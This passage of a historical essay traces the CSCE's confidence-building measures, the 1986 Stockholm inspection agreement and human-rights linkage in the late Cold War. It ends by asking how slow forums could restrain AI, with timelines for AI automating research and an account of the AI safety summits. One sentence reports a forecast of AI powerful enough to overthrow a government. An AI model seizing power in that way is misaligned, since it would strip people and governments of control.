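The 1975 measures failed their first serious test in 1981, when the Soviet Union moved large forces and held a big exercise near Poland to intimidate Solidarity. Lachowski and Rotfeld judge that the measures had almost no effect on this behaviour.

### The French proposal

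On 25 January 1978 the French government proposed a new conference, open to all the CSCE states, on conventional forces "from the Atlantic to the Urals". France had stayed away from arms control talks since de Gaulle's time, but it now worried about the Warsaw Pact's advantage in tanks and men, which it considered the main source of instability in Europe. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing explained the plan to the United Nations that May. The conference would first agree on better confidence-building measures and then on reductions. France's partners in the European Community supported the first stage and put off a decision on the second.

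The Madrid follow-up meeting spent much of its three years on the terms of this conference. The Soviet side wanted loose terms to avoid strict verification. The final terms were close to the French draft and required the new measures to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to the whole of Europe. Lachowski and Rotfeld note that Leonid Brezhnev had accepted the extension to the Urals in February 1981. He therefore gave up the privilege of the 250-kilometre strip during one of the worst periods of East-West relations, four years before Gorbachev took office.

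### The only arms talks left in January 1984

In late 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles and suspended talks on long-range weapons and on troops in Central Europe. The Stockholm Conference opened on 17 January 1984, when no other East-West arms talks were in session. Soviet diplomats could not have walked out of it in late 1983 because it had not yet met, and they had just spent three years bargaining to get it.

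*From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process* (Kosaka 2026) shows that West European governments deliberately turned the opening of the conference into a meeting of foreign ministers. France suggested this in September 1983. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, was unenthusiastic at first and agreed to go only in December. Sweden and Finland lobbied Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, to attend, and he also came. Gromyko attacked the West in public, but in private he and Shultz agreed to increase their contacts and restart the talks on troops in Central Europe, which resumed in March. As evidence that the conference calmed the crisis, Kosaka quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who recalled that Shultz and Gromyko "were trying to find their way out of the dangerous impasse".

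The conference kept a channel open, and Kosaka suggests that without the ministers' meeting the severe tension might have lasted for months longer. He cites a senior official at a Soviet research institute, who said that Moscow would not have agreed to resume talks in a purely bilateral setting. This is plausible, since a government that has walked out of talks finds it easier to meet its opponent at a multilateral conference. But the two ministers had also met in Madrid the previous September, at the end of another CSCE meeting and a week after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. A veteran interpreter said that meeting was the tensest he had seen in twenty years. The CSCE provided the occasion both times, but by January Reagan had decided to sound more conciliatory and Gromyko was willing to listen.

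The results were also small. The talks that resumed in March never produced an agreement. An attempt in July to restart nuclear negotiations failed, and the superpowers did not agree to resume them until after Reagan's re-election in November. In the meantime, the conference did give diplomats from both alliances a place to discuss security, and James Goodby, the American ambassador there, called it "the only game in town".

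### Two ideas of what to negotiate

A week after the opening, NATO's sixteen members proposed six measures. Governments would exchange information on their forces, forecast their exercises a year ahead, give earlier notice of smaller ones, invite observers, accept inspection and improve communications. The Soviet Union and its allies proposed a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, a treaty against the use of force, a freeze on military budgets, a ban on chemical weapons in Europe and nuclear-free zones. They also offered to develop the 1975 measures further. Since the 1950s, Western governments had asked to see what the other side was doing, while Eastern governments had asked for declarations.

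In the spring of 1984, West European governments suggested that the West discuss the non-use of force if the East would discuss concrete measures. Reagan offered this trade to Konstantin Chernenko in a letter that April and repeated the offer publicly in June. The conference did not agree on working groups for the two subjects until December.

The Stockholm talks sped up in 1985, when both superpowers wanted progress to report at the Geneva summit. Goodby went to Moscow in September and agreed with the Soviet side on an outline of the final document, which left out subjects on which agreement was hopeless, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In their joint statement at Geneva in November, Reagan and Gorbachev noted progress in only one set of arms negotiations, those at Stockholm.

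Then relations between the superpowers worsened again. In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya, and the Soviet government cancelled a ministers' meeting. The British ambassador in Stockholm reported that by the end of May most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at 50 percent or less.

### The Politburo meeting of 26 June 1986

Inspection was the hardest problem. In 1984 Gromyko had called it "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta, 2021) finds that Soviet diplomacy carried on much as before even after Gorbachev's grand disarmament proposal of January 1986. The larger change came after Eduard Shevardnadze replaced Gromyko, because Shevardnadze relied more on his subordinates' views. This gave Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation at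 Stockholm, unusual freedom.

General Secretary Gorbachev invited the negotiator, Grinevsky, to the Politburo meeting of 26 June 1986, a considerable breach of protocol. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, opposed inspection, and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. Hotta describes an alliance of Gorbachev, the foreign minister and Grinevsky that overcame resistance from both the KGB and the armed forces.

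Akhromeev had been happy to propose abolishing nuclear weapons when he expected a refusal, but inspectors would actually arrive.

Kosaka's account of the meeting draws on Hotta's work and on a memoir by Grinevsky and an American colleague from the talks. Grinevsky comes out of the story very well, which is a reason to be careful about who said what. Public events that summer support the main point. On 19 August Grinevsky told the conference that the Soviet Union could agree to on-site inspections, and at a news conference afterwards he said it would accept one or two compulsory ones a year. Ten days later Akhromeev came to Stockholm and announced the acceptance himself. His appearance probably mattered because it committed the army. Without it, Western governments could have suspected that Soviet diplomats were making promises the General Staff would not keep.

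Neither the Chernobyl disaster nor Western firmness explains the decision very well. The explosion at the nuclear power station in April 1986 had made Soviet secrecy look dangerous as well as unattractive, but Hotta concludes that it was not the decisive impetus. The Americans did insist on inspection, but their allies were wavering. On 17 June British officials drew up a compromise that included concessions on inspection. On 25 June, the day before the Politburo met, West German officials finished another, which offered stronger rules for observers instead of inspection. NATO passed a joint version to the Soviet ambassador in July. If Gorbachev had been trying to concede as little as possible, he could have waited to see what the allies would offer.

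### The last three weeks

The West Germans and British were anxious because in May, at a CSCE meeting in Bern on family contacts, the United States had vetoed a compromise at the last minute. The veto had particularly annoyed West Germany. On 9 September the British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, went to Washington to tell Shultz and the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, that this must not happen again.

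Eleven days before the deadline, Moscow was still undecided about its final terms and recalled Grinevsky and his military adviser, General Viktor Tatarnikov, for consultations. According to *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, Western diplomats expected the two men to return with permission to make concessions. Warsaw Pact delegates said Moscow had already gone as far as it could.

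One of the three remaining questions was how to limit inspections. NATO wanted to limit the number each country could request, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to limit the number each country had to accept. Because the Pact had seven members and NATO had sixteen, the Pact would face fewer inspections under its own formula. The negotiators adopted that formula but set the limit at three inspections a year instead of one or two.

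The second question was who would supply the aircraft for aerial inspections. Western negotiators first wanted the inspectors to bring their own, and later proposed planes from neutral countries. On 17 September the *New York Times* reported that Washington was ready to accept Soviet planes. Robert Barry, who had succeeded Goodby, told Congress two weeks later that the leak had an immediate effect on the other side (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). The negotiators settled on a West German phrase under which the two governments would choose the aircraft "by mutual agreement", which in practice let the host insist on its own aircraft.

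The last dispute was over the size of exercise that required notice. In August the Soviet Union had offered 18,000 troops and NATO had asked for 6,000. They settled on 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO gave way at the end, but measured from the August positions, NATO had moved by 7,000 and the Soviet Union by 5,000, so it was a fairly even compromise. To meet the deadline of 19 September the delegates stopped the conference clock that evening, and they adopted the text on 22 September. (Barry suggested to Congress that it might try the same method.)

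### What the Stockholm document required

The rules took effect on 1 January 1987. Like the Final Act, they were politically but not legally binding.

| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet territory covered | Within 250 km of its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Size of exercise requiring notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for amphibious landings and parachute drops |
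| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Observers | If the host wished | Compulsory from 17,000 troops; from 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Annual calendar | None | By 15 November for the following year |
| Largest exercises | No restriction | Over 40,000 troops: only if in the calendar. Over 75,000: only if announced a year before that |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal |

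Suppose the Soviet army had planned an exercise with 30,000 troops near Smolensk, deep inside the country, for June 1988. Under the 1975 measures, the Soviet government would not have had to announce it. The OSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament* (1986) would have required the government to list the exercise in its calendar by 15 November 1987. At least 42 days before the exercise, it would have had to tell the other 34 governments how many troops, tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters would take part, and give map coordinates. It would also have had to invite each of them to send two observers.

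If a government suspected that another was breaking the rules, it could name an area and demand to inspect it. It had to give reasons, but a dispute over them could not delay the visit. The host had 24 hours to reply and had to let the inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air, with their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. They sent their report to all the CSCE states. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, ships, military vehicles and aircraft, but could not close off whole training areas.

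Darilek identifies two large gaps in the Stockholm rules. First, three inspections a year may have been too few to prevent a misunderstanding, let alone a surprise attack, although a government could volunteer for more. Second, the rules were looser for alerts, which were exercises that commanders ordered without warning their own troops. A government had to announce an alert only when it began, and had to admit observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. So even if the rules had been in force in 1981, the Soviet Union could have staged a sudden exercise on Poland's border. NATO could have sent inspectors, but the exercise would still have frightened the Poles.

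The West also failed to get an exchange of information on the normal location and strength of forces. Barry complained that the Soviet side would not even agree to identify the divisions taking part in an exercise, which NATO countries had been doing since 1975.

### Inspections from 1987 to 1990

American officers carried out the first inspection of a Soviet exercise, near Minsk, at the end of August 1987. Inspections were rare because of a quota. The Soviet Union had to accept at most twelve in total over the four years to the end of 1990, and at most one a year from any single country.

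Lachowski and Rotfeld report no major infringements up to the end of the Cold War, but there were smaller disputes. Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (*Journal of Trust Research*), mentions complaints in 1989 that Soviet units on exercise were using special names instead of their peacetime ones. This made it harder for observers to identify the troops and work out how the army was organised. Barry had failed to obtain the same sort of information in 1986.

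The clean record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because by 1988 Gorbachev was preparing to withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe and had no obvious reason to hide an exercise. No crisis like the one over Poland tested the rules again until after the Cold War. When Russia sent its army into Chechnya in December 1994, it did not give notice of the troop concentrations, arguing that the rules did not apply to an internal conflict.

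### Inspection as a precedent

Kosaka credits Stockholm with opening the way to inspection under the 1987 INF Treaty, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and the convention banning chemical weapons. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that "a historical threshold was crossed". Barry had told Congress that the first trials of inspection would help develop a model for the much more demanding job of monitoring arms reductions.

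The order of events fits this account. Stockholm was the first East-West agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted inspection of military activities on its own territory, and fifteen months later Moscow signed a treaty with far more intrusive checks. The Swedish diplomat Lundin also thinks the principle of inspection mattered more than the inspections, which were too few to guard against surprise attack. He adds that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted the principle.

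But Gorbachev made both decisions, and if he had already decided that secrecy was not worth defending, he could have accepted inspection in the INF Treaty without trying it at Stockholm first. Few of the practical arrangements can have carried over either. The Stockholm inspectors watched troops in open country and had no right to enter military installations or look inside vehicles, whereas missile inspectors had to enter bases and count what was there.

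The precedent probably mattered most inside the Soviet government. After August 1986 Akhromeev could hardly object to foreign inspectors in principle, because he had announced their admission himself. Later negotiators could argue about how many inspectors to admit and where. The precedent may have made the INF Treaty easier to conclude, but it was probably not essential.

Darilek finds no clear, direct connection between the confidence-building agreements and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces. He attributes the force reductions far more to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Still, he finds it hard to imagine the two alliances agreeing to cut their armies before they had agreed to announce their manoeuvres.

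### Did the measures build trust?

Hughes finds little evidence that the measures made governments more confident of one another's benign intentions. He gives three reasons. Each side bargained to reveal as little as it could, so transparency was incomplete. The negotiators confused confidence with security, so they focused on what an opponent's army could do rather than what its government intended. The rules were also too rigid to keep up with new technology that changed what counted as a threat.

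NATO's own papers support him. He quotes seven objectives that the alliance drew up in October 1983, before the conference opened. NATO wanted to reduce Eastern secrecy, discourage the political use of force, and make it difficult for the Warsaw Pact to mount an effective attack while obeying the rules. Building trust in the Soviet Union was not one of the seven objectives, and the agreement produced little trust at first. Senator Alfonse D'Amato, who chaired Barry's hearing, said nine days after the agreement's adoption that he doubted the sincerity of the Soviets and their allies, and Barry himself called faithful implementation "a big if".

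Hughes's finding therefore weakens Kosaka's argument less than it seems to. A government can find advance notice useful without trusting the sender, as long as it can check the information. Darilek says that European armies got used to routinely telling one another about their activities, and considers this more important than the details, many of which intelligence services already knew. But the result was predictability, which is a more modest achievement than trust, so the name "confidence-building" is misleading.

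Desjardins (1996) argues more broadly in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that enthusiasts have oversold confidence-building and underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreements. In her view, such measures require as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security and carry the same risk of failure, but produce far fewer substantial results. According to Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, she also criticised specialists for applying the label to too many state actions, which makes the record look better than it is.

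The history of Stockholm gives her some support. The Stockholm document came more than eight years after the French proposal, and Kosaka concedes that it did not remove a single soldier, tank or warhead. By contrast, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty less than ten months after the Politburo agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately, and their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The INF talks had begun in 1981, though, so this comparison makes them look a little faster than they were.

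But the INF Treaty was not an option in 1984 or 1985. The more ambitious alternative in conventional arms control was the Vienna negotiation on troop cuts, which ran from 1973 to about the end of the Cold War and achieved nothing. The Stockholm negotiators did better by attempting less. Desjardins is right that the effort was out of proportion to the military result, but there was no quicker way to get a larger result while Chernenko led the Soviet Union.

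### Cause or consequence?

Relations did not improve after governments adopted measures in 1975, as they should have if the measures caused better relations. The improvement after September 1986 is easier to see, but the first important event was the Reykjavik summit three weeks later, which broke down over missile defence. Darilek thinks Gorbachev's speech to the United Nations in December 1988 helped calm Western fears, and that his decision to let events in Eastern Europe take their course calmed them further. The rules on manoeuvres did not lead to either the speech or the decision.

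The reverse explanation fits the dates better. NATO proposed inspection in January 1984, and the Soviet Union rejected it for more than two years, in the same forum and with much the same arguments. It accepted after a new general secretary overruled his army. The Soviet side also refused an exchange of information at Stockholm and agreed to it only in November 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen. At about the same time, negotiators abandoned a plan to include strict limits on exercises in the conventional forces treaty, partly because the Soviet threat had faded and the limits no longer seemed worth the trouble.

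Lachowski and Rotfeld conclude that military confidence-building measures are one result of a wider change in relations and do not cause that change. They call confidence a "fair-weather" feature. Russia's suspension of the information exchange in 2023, during its war against Ukraine, supports their view.

Even so, the negotiations survived poor East-West relations. Brezhnev agreed in 1981 to extend the measures to the Urals, and the conference opened in the decade's worst winter for those relations. When Gorbachev wanted an early agreement with the West in the summer of 1986, his diplomats already had an outline text, a deadline and a list of unresolved points. Without the conference, he would probably still have accepted inspection in the missile talks the following year, but the Soviet army would then have had to admit foreigners to its missile bases without first getting used to them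 at its manoeuvres.

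## Which did more, the human-rights norms or the military measures?

The human-rights norms did more to end communist rule in 1989, while the military measures contributed more to the arms agreements that came before. The case for crediting either with the Soviet break-up of 1991 is weak. In the table, "military measures" includes the negotiations as well as the rules they produced, because the negotiations often mattered more.

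| Test | Human-rights norms | Military measures |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet retrenchment and arms agreements, 1986-88 | Little effect | Some effect, through the precedent of inspection |
| Fall of the communist parties, 1989 | Real effect in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, less in Poland and Hungary | Slight and indirect |
| Soviet break-up, 1991 | Unclear, probably small | None that anyone has shown |
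| Who carried the effect | Citizens, campaigners and Western diplomats | Diplomats and general staffs |
| Best evidence of a link to a decision | The Stasi's order of 1989 to avoid political arrests | The Politburo's acceptance of inspection in 1986 |
| Dependence on Gorbachev | Very high for results, low for the demands themselves | High for inspection, lower for the talks |

The decision on the military measures is better documented. Historians know when the Politburo discussed inspection, who opposed it and who overruled him. But this evidence connects the Stockholm talks only to the Soviet decision on inspection. To credit the talks with helping to end the Cold War, one has to argue that inspection eased the way to the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev would probably have signed anyway. The Stasi's order was a smaller decision, but it is much closer to the outcome because it changed how investigators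 treated would-be emigrants in the months before the East German government fell.

The norms and the military measures also affected different people. The military measures applied to general staffs, which had to admit inspectors, while the norms mattered to the kind of citizens who founded Civic Forum. The military talks could still have affected 1989. The historian Oliver Bange argues in APuZ that the CSCE and the Stockholm Conference made East and West less afraid of each other, and that this was a condition for a peaceful ending. That autumn Moscow did not order its troops in East Germany to act against the demonstrators, and most East German soldiers saw no need to act either. Bange's argument is plausible for Moscow, since a leadership that expected a Western attack would have found it harder to let East Germany go. It is less plausible for the soldiers, who had many other reasons not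 to shoot their neighbours.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, both sides could quote the Final Act, which protects the territorial integrity of states but also affirms the self-determination of peoples. Kosaka notes that these principles can be hard to reconcile. Lithuania and Ukraine had Helsinki groups from 1976, so a link between the Final Act and the break-up is conceivable, but the failed coup and the ambitions of the republics' leaders explain the break-up well enough without it.

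Gorbachev's arrival changed little on human rights or military measures for about a year. At a CSCE meeting on human rights in Ottawa in May and June 1985, the Soviet delegation rejected criticism as interference, and the meeting ended without a document. Gorbachev defended this position in a letter to Reagan, refusing "any negotiations relating to human rights in the Soviet Union". The Stockholm talks also made little progress. Gorbachev then changed course on both subjects within a month. According to Hermann Wentker's chapter in Hechenblaikner and Brait, he announced "a turnaround on human rights" at the foreign ministry on 28 May 1986. On 26 June, he backed his negotiator on inspection.

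This makes the two hard to rank, because both concessions may have come from the same change of mind. Wentker attributes the military concession to Gorbachev's new view that Soviet security had to take account of other states' security, and to his wish to move money from the armed forces to civilian uses. To that extent, both sets of results depended on Gorbachev, but the earlier pressure for them did not. Citizens cited the Final Act under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, and Western diplomats asked for inspection before Gorbachev took office.

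### Rights first, or a neglected military side?

Daniel Thomas and Sarah Snyder put human rights at the centre of their accounts of the CSCE, and much of the later research has done the same. Pap, who surveys the main books of the past 25 years, says the military side of the CSCE is often neglected.

Kosaka wants historians to give the military measures equal attention. He agrees that the Helsinki effect weakened authoritarian rule in Eastern Europe. But he points out that the 35 governments quarrelled bitterly over human rights, while all of them wanted to reduce the risk of war. He also quotes J. Macintosh, who in a 1993 encyclopedia article called the talks on confidence-building "the primary process that signalled the end of the Cold War for most Europeans".

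That may be a fair account of how people felt at the time, but a white flag also signals a surrender without causing it. The fact that historians have neglected the military talks doesn't show how much the talks mattered either. Kosaka is most persuasive in arguing the narrower point that these talks kept governments in contact in the early 1980s, when the Soviet authorities had crushed the monitoring groups and talks on human rights were producing little. He thinks this contact helped create the conditions for the Helsinki effect to work later.

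The historian Anna Graf-Steiner, also in Hechenblaikner and Brait, doubts that the Final Act or the follow-up meetings eased tensions in Europe by themselves. She describes the human-rights provisions of 1975 as window-dressing in the short term and argues that Basket III showed its full potential only when conditions favored change. Her account fits the record up to 1985 well. The military provisions followed a similar pattern, achieving almost nothing in their first decade.

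### Madrid after martial law

The Madrid follow-up meeting nearly collapsed after General Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland in December 1981. The danger came at least as much from Washington as from Moscow, because the Reagan administration wanted to punish the Soviet Union and make any concluding document conditional on better treatment of people in the Eastern bloc. Wentker credits Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, with persuading the Americans not to abandon the talks. The delegations went home in the spring of 1982 but agreed to return in November.

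Soviet leaders still wanted their disarmament conference, and West European governments had their own reason to return to the talks for it. These governments were about to accept NATO's new missiles while hundreds of thousands of people marched against them in cities such as London and Bonn. Kosaka shows that the governments valued the conference partly as proof that they were working for arms control. Bange considers the Europeans' shared interest in confidence-building an important part of what held the Madrid meeting together. The Soviet Union's need for Western trade and West Germany's desire to keep families in touch also helped.

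The United States had at first rejected the conference. According to Jonas Kaiser's chapter in Hechenblaikner and Brait, it agreed only after receiving promises of humanitarian improvements in the Warsaw Pact countries, and its chief delegate, Max Kampelman, explicitly tied American consent to the release of prominent dissidents. So Soviet leaders made concessions on rights to get the conference.

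We cannot add up the separate effects of the human-rights norms and the military measures, because the new rules on divided families and the Stockholm Conference came out of one bargain at Madrid. At Belgrade, Western delegates had pressed the Soviet Union on rights without offering a military conference in return, and had won no new commitments. If nobody had pressed on rights at Madrid, the Americans might have blocked the conference, or Moscow might have got it with fewer concessions. Giving the norms full credit for the rules and the military side full credit for the conference would count the same bargain twice.

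### The failure at Bern in 1986

The Madrid document also provided for several smaller meetings, including the one in Ottawa and one on human contacts that opened in Bern in mid-April 1986. West Germany had high hopes for the Bern meeting because it wanted easier family contacts across the border with East Germany. Chancellor Kohl had mentioned the meeting in a letter to Gorbachev in January.

The Soviet delegate, Yuri Kashlev, arrived with unusually flexible instructions. He persuaded the other Eastern delegations to accept a substantial text based on a proposal by the neutral and non-aligned states, although the East Germans thought he was conceding too much. The text included provisions for family reunions in emergencies, but the Americans vetoed it. Michael Novak, who led their delegation, thought it had too many loopholes, and he cared more about settling individual cases than about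 new wording. Shortly before the meeting ended, the Soviet side gave him a list of 36 emigration applications it had approved, but he did not change his mind. The Americans argued that Eastern governments were keeping fewer of their existing promises, so a new agreement had to set a higher standard. The meeting closed on 27 May without a document.

Kosaka argues that the disappointment pushed West Germany to seek success at Stockholm. Officials in Bonn had their compromise package for the military talks ready within a month. Wentker, by contrast, writes that the West German government did not regard Bern as a failure and expected the discussions there to help at the coming Vienna meeting. His evidence includes a foreign ministry circular of 28 May, the day after the Bern meeting ended, when officials had good reason to present the result favorably.

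Still, the West German effort probably began before Bern, and the veto made it more urgent. Kosaka himself reports that Genscher urged his European colleagues on 25 February to make Stockholm a success, and that British officials were discussing a compromise by 12 May, while the Bern meeting was still going on.

Even so, the Bern meeting makes it harder to assess the human-rights norms and the military measures separately. It produced no agreement on human contacts, but the disappointment contributed to an agreement on military inspection that September. Stefan Lehne, an Austrian delegate at the later Vienna meeting, thought the two alliances' strong interest in talks on conventional forces also helped the human-rights negotiations there.

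### Did Moscow trade rights for security?

Bange makes the boldest claim about how the two were connected. In his view, Gorbachev's government bought military security with concessions on human rights.

His central piece of evidence comes from the Vienna meeting. In November 1987 Soviet officials privately told their East German colleagues that Moscow and Washington had struck a deal that covered all their negotiations at once. The United States would agree to the INF Treaty, the NATO countries would join talks on conventional forces, and the West would accept a human-rights conference in Moscow. In return, the Warsaw Pact governments would have to:

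- let people leave and enter their countries freely;
- answer travel applications in writing and give reasons for any refusal;
- allow Helsinki monitoring groups;
- settle outstanding cases within six months.

The East German diplomats were shocked and protested several times, which Bange says they had never done before. According to Pap's summary of an earlier chapter by Bange, the Stasi saw the Soviet policy as a "sell-out" that gave up control over society for military security. A Stasi report of January 1988, which Simon Graham discusses in Hechenblaikner and Brait, complained that the West was making concessions on rights a precondition for further disarmament. Graham thinks this amounted to an accusation of blackmail. The Stasi's reaction is understandable, because free travel directly threatened a ruling party that depended on a closed border, and having fewer missiles did nothing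 to help it.

Western governments linked human rights to arms talks. In December 1986 the United States held that the Soviet side could have a mandate for conventional arms talks only if it made far-reaching concessions on rights, and France took a similar position in April 1987.

It is much less certain that this linkage explains Gorbachev's decisions. The Soviet officials in November 1987 were talking to East German allies whose consent they needed. It was easier to tell them that Washington demanded free travel than that Gorbachev himself had come to support it.

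The dates also fit the story badly. Gorbachev had let Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile in December 1986 and had released other prisoners during 1987, before the supposed deal. Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, so if he did it in exchange for the Vienna document's human-rights provisions, he then waited more than a year for the Warsaw Pact governments to accept them. And if Washington had already agreed to the Moscow conference, it is odd that it withheld its consent until the last days of the Vienna meeting. The Soviet officials may have presented a list of American conditions as a finished agreement.

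Rights were one obstacle to the talks on conventional forces, and disagreement among the Western governments was another. For nearly a year, until the summer of 1987, they argued over who should take part. The United States wanted only the 23 members of the two alliances, while France wanted a close connection to all 35 CSCE states.

Graham gives Gorbachev's reforms more weight than bargaining. He finds the Stasi's analysis conspiratorial and thinks the Stasi overlooked a simpler reason for Western caution, that the West doubted the reforms would last. East Germany's foreign intelligence service similarly reported in February 1989 that the outcome of the Vienna meeting would have been impossible without Gorbachev's reform policy.

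Bange's thesis works better for East Germany than for the Soviet Union. Erich Honecker's government did not want to reform, and it gave way in the last days at Vienna because Moscow pressed it to. Willi Schrenk describes two of its concessions in Hechenblaikner and Brait. The government accepted the right of Helsinki groups to operate, and it agreed to abolish a rule that forced Western visitors to exchange a fixed daily sum into East German marks at an artificial rate. That rule had been earning the state about 300 million West German marks a year. It made little difference to Honecker whether Gorbachev acted from conviction or for the sake of the arms talks, since the Soviet government wanted the document and expected him to sign it.

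## What can a slow forum achieve for AI restraint?

Yuri Orlov founded the first group to monitor the Helsinki Final Act nine months after the signing, but the communist governments of Eastern Europe stayed in power for more than thirteen years after that. The CSCE was a slow forum, a standing negotiation whose main results, if any, arrive years after it begins. Governments have been setting up forums on AI since 2023. If these are as slow, the technology may have changed radically before they achieve much.

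The table counts the CSCE's delays from August 1975. The last two columns add the same delays to November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and to December 2026.

| CSCE effect | Date | Delay | Same delay from Nov 2023 | Same delay from Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitoring group | May 1976 | 9 months | 2024 | 2027 |
| Better rules for divided families | September 1983 | 8 years | 2031 | 2035 |
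| Crisis channel at Stockholm | January 1984 | 8.5 years | 2032 | 2035 |
| Agreement on on-site inspection | September 1986 | 11 years | 2034 | 2038 |
| Revolutions in Eastern Europe | Autumn 1989 | 14 years | 2038 | 2041 |

If anything, these dates are too early. Diplomats had been negotiating for two years by August 1975. The Bletchley declaration was only a few pages long, so 2023 may match the start of the Helsinki talks better than their end.

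### How much time there may be

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human expert, was at least most of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

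Patel's argument starts from mathematics. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 a model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is a lot like the mathematics at which these models excel. A researcher can test whether a new training method works without knowing why, so persistence and wide reading help a lot. Once models do this research themselves, he expects them to make many years of progress in one. He sees signs that this has begun. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three months inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It found that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

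Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the last step. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil points out that a runaway acceleration requires AI to keep getting vastly more out of a fixed stock of computing power and data. He puts the chance of this in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

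Others expect less time than Patel does. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says it is slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows development, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

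AI could take over AI research well before it takes over most other jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, quotes a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the change Patel describes. Such critics have a point about ordinary work, and Patel concedes that he has argued for a year and a half that the models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. But for AI restraint, the date when AI takes over AI research probably matters more, because development might then become too fast for any negotiation to keep up.

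If Patel is right about 2030, a process would reach only the first row of the table in time, whether it began in 2023 or begins now. If full automation comes in 2040, a process that began in 2023 would have time for every row, while one that begins now would have time for inspection but miss the last row by about a year. Erdil's median also implies a 50% chance that full automation comes sooner. On Christiano's forecast, even nine months could be too long.

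The table is weaker evidence of how long diplomats need than it seems. The Politburo accepted inspection at a meeting in June 1986, and negotiators adopted the final text less than three months later. For most of the eleven years before the Politburo's decision, no Soviet leader would have agreed to inspection, so the delay was mainly a wait for Gorbachev. An AI forum could find willing leaders next year, or it could wait longer than the CSCE did and never find them.

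### What the AI summits changed

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do serious, even catastrophic harm, and promised to co-operate in studying the risks. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the following summit, how they would judge whether a model was too dangerous. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they set. In February 2025 the American and British governments refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. The New Delhi summit a year later was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

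Some conduct did change. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models at about the time of the Bletchley summit, and companies let them examine some models before release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon first published frameworks for severe risks after the Seoul summit, around the time of the Paris deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul summit did not prompt those. These changes all concern testing and disclosure, and it is much harder to find a company that has held back a model because of a promise it made at a summit.

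The United Nations has moved more slowly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the first to take place in Geneva in July 2026. The panel is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two against, including the United States, which has the most advanced AI developers. The panel may eventually help governments agree on facts, but it has no power over developers.

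Support for the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

### Washington and Beijing

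The talks between the United States and China matter more than any of these, because most leading AI developers are in those two countries. Their officials met once in Geneva, in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

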